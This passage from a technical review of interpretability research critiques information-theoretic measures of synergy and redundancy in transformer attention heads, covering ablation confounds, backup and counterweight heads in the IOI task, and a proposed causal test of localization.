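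| Heads removed | From middle layers | From outer layers | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 highest-ranked | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| 50 at random | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| 50 lowest-ranked | 10 | 40 | 7 |

This order matches what both studies found, but it doesn't depend on synergy. Comparing against randomly selected heads doesn't rule this out, because random selection spreads the removed heads evenly over the layers and leaves most of each layer working, whereas removing the top quarter of a ranking that follows depth can take out nearly all the heads in a few layers.

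The fine-tuning result has the same weakness. Training the most synergistic half of the heads mostly means training heads in the middle layers, and the experiment did not compare this with training a random selection of middle-layer heads.

Comparing heads within layers would control for depth. One would remove the most synergistic quarter of the heads in every layer, and separately the least synergistic quarter, so that both sets have the same distribution over depth. If removing the most synergistic quarter still does more damage, depth cannot be the reason. One could also match the two sets by the average norm of their outputs. Neither Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a control matched by layer or by norm. Zhang and colleagues did leave the first and last layers out of their head ablation, which removes the most extreme positions but still compares heads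 at different depths.

This is a real danger, as Amjad and colleagues' work on image classifiers shows. Their result reversed when they ranked neurons within layers instead of across the whole network.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that the inverted U is a by-product of the transformer architecture. They respond that in Pythia-1B the pattern is absent at the start of training and forms as the model learns, although the architecture stays fixed. This is good evidence against a purely architectural explanation, but it doesn't separate synergy from depth, because the layers also develop different functions during training. The same argument would apply to any property of heads that comes to vary with depth during training, including the persistence of their norms.

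Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues draw a stronger argument from existing research on pruning. Several studies they cite found that skipping or deleting middle layers causes little loss in performance, and one found that early layers contribute more. If middle layers are that dispensable, depth alone would not obviously predict heavy damage from removing middle-layer heads. They reconcile the findings by proposing that the pruning studies used tasks that need little integration of information, whereas mathematical reasoning needs a lot.

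That proposal can be tested with their own prompts. If it is right, removing the synergistic heads should do much more harm on reasoning prompts than on grammar correction, relative to removing other heads. But the published divergence results don't separate the prompt categories, and the accuracy test used only mathematics, so the reconciliation is still a hypothesis.

Riedl and Rosas overstate the evidence when they call the core "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration". The experiments compared how much damage different removals do, but did not compare tasks that demand integration with tasks that don't. In summarizing the evidence for their three main examples, Riedl and Rosas credit the study with identifying a cause through ablation and with showing control through fine-tuning. In their guidelines in the same paper, they warn that synergy in recorded activity is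 not the same as synergy under intervention. Since Rosas co-wrote both the study and the paper endorsing it, the endorsement is not independent.

The comparison with brains has also lost some support. The abstract of *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, by the same four researchers as the follow-up (Zhang, Shen and colleagues), describes synergistic cores as remarkably similar to the human brain. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process*, Zhang and colleagues say they make purely computational claims and do not argue for biological equivalence.

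### "Synergy heads" in multimodal models

*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same terms for something quite different. It studies models that answer questions about images, and sorts heads by how the output changes when part of the input is hidden. It does not estimate MI or PID atoms.

The method compares vectors by direction. The similarity of two vectors is ½(1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for opposite ones.

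1. Replace a head's output with random noise that has the same mean and covariance, and measure how far the layer's output turns. If it hardly turns compared with the other heads in the layer, call the head redundant.
2. Compute each remaining head's output four times: with the full input, with the image tokens replaced by noise, with the text tokens replaced by noise, and with both replaced.
3. Score the head's visual information as the similarity between the full output and the output with only the image intact, minus the similarity between the full output and the output with nothing intact. Score its language information in the same way, with only the text intact.
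4. Discard as redundant any head whose output hardly changes when both inputs are hidden. Call a head visual or language if only that score is positive, or if its share of the two scores is unusually high. Call all the others synergy heads.

"Redundant" here means that a head has little effect, not that another head carries the same information. "Synergy" means that a head uses image and text in fairly typical proportions. The method also computes a number for synergy by subtracting the visual and language scores from the total change, but Qin and colleagues state that this number "is not the true synergy measure" and don't use it to sort the heads.

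The method can put a head in this group even if the head only adds separate contributions from the image and the text. Suppose its output is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of length 1, one from the image, one from the text and one that is always present, and hiding an input removes only that input's vector. The visual and language scores are then both 0.12, so the head is perfectly balanced, and the leftover number is −0.03. If typical heads are also near balance, the method classifies this head as a synergy head.

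| Study | Heads labelled synergistic | Heads labelled redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | S→S ranks higher than R→R | R→R ranks higher than S→S |
| Zhang and colleagues (as "composition" and "preservation") | S→S exceeds R→R | R→R exceeds S→S |
| Qin and colleagues | Similar reliance on image and text | Little effect, or little response to the input |

Qin and colleagues reduce errors by rescaling the image and text contributions inside the synergy heads during generation, which moves the visual share towards a chosen target, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mention an object missing from the picture fell from 51.0% to 36.7%, and accuracy on POPE rose from 84.0% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the share of such captions fell from 27.2% to 23.3% and accuracy on POPE rose from 88.4% to 89.1%. Lowering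 the visual share instead could make a model hallucinate where it had been correct.

These results are evidence that the balance between image and text in certain heads affects hallucination. They aren't evidence about whether heads with high S→S matter more, because the two methods could pick out entirely different heads. The synergy-redundancy rank also averages over all tokens, so each head has one fixed position, whereas Qin and colleagues found that heads change type as the model writes. Some language heads become synergy heads when the next word depends on the image, and synergy heads tend to turn back into language heads when it doesn't.

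## Testing whether information measures find the computation

Experiments that remove heads in order of synergy leave open whether the damage comes from synergy or from depth. Better controls could settle that. A more basic problem is that two units can have identical information values even though the model uses only one of them, and no amount of recorded data can fix this.

### Two heads with the same bit

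Suppose heads A and B each write one bit, which is 1 if the sentence is in the past tense and 0 if it is in the present, so A = B on every prompt. Both tenses are equally common. The model computes its output Y, either "was" (1) or "is" (0), from A alone, so Y = A.

Each head has 1 bit of MI with Y, the pair also has 1 bit, and all of it is redundant. Exchanging the labels A and B leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so no measure computed from that distribution, including MI and every PID atom, can distinguish the two heads. But setting A to 0 makes the model answer "is" on every prompt, while setting B to 0 changes nothing.

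At least three other models would produce exactly the same recordings. The table gives the share of outputs that change when someone sets one or both heads to 0.

| How the model gets its output | A set to 0 | B set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads only B | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 if both heads write 1 (AND) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 if either head writes 1 (OR) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

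All four models have 1 bit of redundancy, but only the OR model still works when either head is removed. So redundancy in recordings doesn't guarantee robustness. Mechanistic Validity's *Partial Information Decomposition*, a guide to PID as a tool for analysing groups of model components, recommends it for judging robustness. According to the guide, high redundancy means that ablating one head has little effect, and PID can distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. But in the first row of the table, B is irrelevant even though it is fully redundant with A.

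The guide's example run also uses too few prompts (40) for the tool's default of 8 bins. If the target also has 8 bins, two heads that are independent of it would together appear to have about 1.8 nats of MI with it, out of a possible 2.08.

Now suppose B agrees with A on only 90% of prompts, and the output still reads only A. B has 0.53 bits of MI with the output but no effect on it. The recordings are more useful in this case, because B adds no information about the output once A is known, whereas A adds 0.47 bits once B is known. If we know that the output reads exactly one of these two heads, it must be A. Without that assumption, the output might read a third head that always agrees with A, and then removing A would not change the output either.

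The observed joint distribution does not determine which unit the model uses, but it can narrow the candidates when combined with assumptions about which units the output could depend on. Most of the narrowing comes from prompts that break the usual correlation between units, so these prompts are worth looking for.

### When removing a used head changes little

The OR model illustrates the opposite error. Each head seems unimportant when removed alone, although the model relies on the information they share.

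The best-known real case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads help write the correct name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier work had identified as backups, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

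To check that the backups' response was preserving the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

Their method finds backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again with a chosen "primary" set of heads removed. It ranks heads by how much the size of the effect grows. With the name movers as the primary set, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone.

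As a control, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave only 40% on held-out prompts, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the removal disrupts the model.

The evidence beyond this task is weaker. The ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve held-out cases, which involved four kinds of head, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

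### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the apparent repair comes from components that oppose a signal all the time, rather than from backup components that wait until another one fails. Removing the signal also removes the opposition.

Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the correct answer, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Removing the first neuron's signal also removes the second neuron's effect, so the total falls by 1.5 instead of 2. No other part of the model has replaced the first neuron's contribution, although the smaller drop makes it look as though the model made up a quarter of the loss.

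Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons by a controlled amount λ, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. If a component switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it always responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line,

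contribution = own + γλ.

A component is a counterweight if its slope γ is negative. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±½ fairly well. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

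This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, although most of it comes from one task and from components selected because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. It is compatible with Gong and colleagues' freezing result, because freezing a head blocks its response whether it switches on or responds in proportion.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in one model, Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, the net backup response grew, and other heads that normally suppress the predicted word almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to later heads made the suppressing heads contribute more but did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups may respond through less direct routes.

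MI ignores sign, so a redundancy estimate would treat a counterweight like a backup. In the example with two neurons, the counterweight's activity is proportional to that of the neuron it opposes, which makes the two completely redundant. Removing only the second unit distinguishes a counterweight from a backup. Removing the counterweight raises the logit difference by 0.5, but it has no effect once the first neuron's signal is gone. Removing a backup has a larger effect after its partner is gone.

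The dose also affects ordinary ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to zero puts true statements at λ = −2, well beyond the normal value for a false statement, and false statements at λ = +2, which *strengthens* the correct signal. Replacing the activation with its average, 2, gives λ = 0 for both.

### Using redundancy to choose groups

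Redundancy estimates can still help decide which heads to remove together. In GPT-2 Small, testing each head only with its five most redundant partners reduces the number of pairs from 10,296 to at most 720. A shortlist like this is essential in larger models or for groups of three or more heads.

Gong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this could work. A ranking based on which heads are active together scored 93% at finding the documented backups, almost as well as their own method. But removing its top eight heads along with the name movers poorly reproduced the effect of removing the real backups. The resulting logit difference was off by 1.79, compared with 1.24 for a random set and 0.99 for their method. Co-activity therefore seems better for suggesting candidates than for choosing a final group.

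A shortlist based on redundancy will also miss any backup head whose output is constant in the intact model, because a constant has no MI with anything. Gong and colleagues prove that such a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can all match those of an irrelevant head. The IOI backups were easier to find because they were already contributing in the intact model.

Redundancy estimates are more useful when the primary heads are unknown. Once the name movers in GPT-2 Small are known, for example, testing the other 141 heads with and without them takes only 284 evaluations of the model on the chosen prompts.

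### A direct test of information flow

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether a measure based on recordings predicts the effects of interventions. Their measure tracks a variable M, called the message, through a network. The flow of M through a neuron V is

F_M(V) = max I(M; X_V | X_S), over all sets S of neurons in the same layer.

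Here X_V is the neuron's activity and X_S is the activity of the neurons in S, which can be empty. Taking the maximum includes synergy in a neuron's flow, so each source of an exclusive-or has 1 bit of flow. The flow on a connection leaving the neuron is F_M(V) multiplied by the absolute value of the connection's weight.

This definition cannot solve the two-head problem, since both heads would have 1 bit of flow. Venkatesh and colleagues give counterexamples themselves. A neuron can have a large flow but no effect if its outgoing weights are all zero, and it can have an effect but no flow if it acts as a gate. For an example of a gate, let M be a fair bit, let W be 0 or −2 with equal probability and independent of M, and let the output be M + W, with negative values replaced by zero. The output has 0.31 bits of MI with M. Fixing W at 0 raises this to 1 bit, even though W had no flow of M.

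Venkatesh and colleagues therefore tested how often flow predicts effects in practice, using small classifiers trained on data with a built-in bias. They estimated the flow of two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex in census data, by training separate classifiers to predict each message from the neurons' activity. They then removed connections one at a time and measured the change in accuracy, or in the output's dependence on the protected attribute.

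| Data | Hidden neurons | Relation between a connection's flow and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | Larger flow, larger effect, with wide scatter |
| Census income | 3 | Same pattern, stronger |
| Handwritten digits | 30, in five layers | Very poor linear fit, low correlations |

Part of the relationship in the small networks may come from the weights, because removing a connection with a large weight usually has a larger effect, and the weight is already a factor in the flow. Ranking connections by weight alone would be the obvious baseline.

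Another of their experiments avoids this objection. They gradually weakened the neurons or connections with the most information about the protected attribute relative to the label. In the synthetic networks, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. When they instead weakened those with the most information about the label relative to the protected attribute, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose. Weight size alone can't explain this difference, because both rankings of connections use the weights in the same way and neither ranking of neurons uses them.

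The digit result is more worrying for language models. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in the larger network, but that network has only 30 hidden neurons, while one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072. The maximum also becomes impractical to compute. For one of 12 heads in a layer, it is taken over 2,048 possible sets of other heads, and for one of 3,072 neurons, it is taken over 2^3,071 sets of other neurons.

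*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to a direct check on transformers. Xu grouped heads that were active together, removed each group, and compared the damage with that from removing matched random groups. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the identified groups did more damage. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping was about three standard deviations stronger than in random partitions, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. A clear statistical pattern in recordings can therefore point to heads the model doesn't need.

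### Setting the sources by intervention

A researcher can give MI a causal meaning by setting the values of A and B instead of recording them. The researcher sets each to 0 or 1 at random, independently of the prompt and of each other, records the output, and applies the usual formulas to these data.

Randomising the heads independently gives 1 bit of unique information for A and nothing for B when the model reads only A, and the reverse when it reads only B. The AND and OR models both have the atoms given earlier for an AND gate. Randomising the heads thus distinguishes some models that looked the same in the recordings, but not AND from OR. In a real language model, setting head outputs independently can also create combinations that never occur on normal text.

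*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) decomposes the size of an effect instead of MI. The causal power of a set of variables is the largest difference that setting their values can make to the average output. The redundant part for two variables is the smaller of their separate powers, and the other parts follow by subtraction, as in PID. For the model that reads only A, all the causal power is unique to A.

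Taking the smaller value brings back the weakness of MMI. Suppose the output is A + B. Each head can change it by 1, and both together can change it by 2. Jansma's formula then gives 1 unit of redundancy, 1 unit of synergy and no unique power, even though each head contributes separately. Jansma notes that other definitions of redundancy are possible, so researchers who intervene to establish cause must still choose a definition.

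### Interactions measured by ablation

Another group of methods skips MI and asks whether the effects of several heads add up. Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, use the Harsanyi dividend, the formula that Bouchaffra applied to entropies. Here the value v of a group is the model's performance when only that group works normally. For two heads, the dividend is

v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

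Qu and colleagues disabled heads in Llama and Qwen models by making their attention uniform, then measured the log odds of the correct answer. To limit the number of combinations, they treated heads that share keys and values as one player, which left eight players and 256 combinations in each layer. Most dividends were close to zero, a few were large and positive, and some were negative.

They interpret negative dividends as competition, but backup heads produce them too. If either of two heads alone can produce the right answer, then v(A), v(B) and v(A,B) are all 1 and v(neither) is 0, so the dividend is −1.

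The sign can also depend on what replaces a disabled head. The next table covers the earlier models in which A and B always agree, and uses the share of correct answers as the value.

| Dividend for A and B | Replaced by 0 | Replaced by 1 | Replaced by the value from a random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| OR | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Whether two sources interact also depends on the scale that defines "no interaction", as Van Santen and colleagues point out. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the log odds of the right answer, starting from even odds. Their effects add exactly on the log-odds scale, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, one head raises the chance of the right answer from 50% to 88%, and both raise it to 98%, so the second head seems partly redundant.

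*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single signed number to describe an interaction. Its method measures how much restoring a component reduces the model's error with every possible combination of the other components left intact. The component's unique value is the smallest reduction. Its redundancy is the reduction from restoring it alone minus the smallest reduction, and its synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from restoring it alone. For the parity of three bits, common pairwise scores give either zero or ±¼ for each pair, whereas this method gives every bit a synergy of ½.

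Aghilar and colleagues report that the method separated backup heads from synergistic pairs in the IOI task. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten components, but testing every combination of all 144 heads would be impossible. They also acknowledge that the choice of replacement values determines what the method measures.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect activation patching measures, even for a single unit, depends partly on the state of other components. In the IOI task, this hid some conditionally important heads and inflated the importance of others. Reporting patching scores from several contexts is therefore safer than relying on one score.

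### A test of localization

Suppose a researcher estimates how much usable information about tense each attention head in GPT-2 Small carries, and claims that the model uses tense in the highest-ranked heads. A sound test of that claim could run as follows.

1. Rank the heads on one set of prompts. Before intervening, write down which heads should affect the choice between "was" and "is", and which groups should do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects.
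2. Use new prompts for the interventions, including sentence patterns that played no part in the ranking. Patch each head's output between sentences that differ only in tense, in both directions, and measure the logit difference. Also measure a choice that shouldn't depend on tense, such as "was" against "were".
3. Match the top three of the 12 heads in each layer with lower-ranked heads from the same layer whose outputs have similar norms.
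4. See whether cheaper rankings predict the effects equally well. One baseline is the norm of the head's output. Another is gradient attribution, which multiplies the change in a head's output by the gradient of the logit difference and so approximates patching without a separate run for every head.
5. Patch the redundant pairs and larger groups too, and compare them with groups from the same layers that have similar single-head effects but less redundancy. Record what each head does alone and after its partners have been patched, to separate backups from counterweights.
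6. Patch all the heads together as a check on the intervention. If even this doesn't change the answer, small effects from single heads say little about the ranking.

The possible results have different implications.

| Result on new prompts | What follows |
|---|---|
| High-ranked heads affect tense more than matched heads do, and the ranking improves on the baselines | Supports localization |
| Single heads have little effect, but the predicted groups have much more than matched groups | Supports localization to groups, not to single heads |
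| High-ranked heads also affect choices unrelated to tense | The heads matter, but not specifically for tense |
| Norm or gradient attribution predicts the effects equally well | The information measure adds nothing for this purpose |
| High-ranked heads and groups do no more than matched ones, although patching all heads works | Refutes localization by this ranking |

The last result is a refutation only if the test is precise enough to detect an effect of a useful size, so the researcher should decide in advance what size would be useful.

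A head that merely copies the tense from an earlier position would also produce the first result, because the model uses what the head writes. To claim that the head *works out* the tense, the researcher would have to show that the same probe cannot read the tense from the vectors the head attends to, and that changing the relevant clues in those vectors changes what the head writes about tense.
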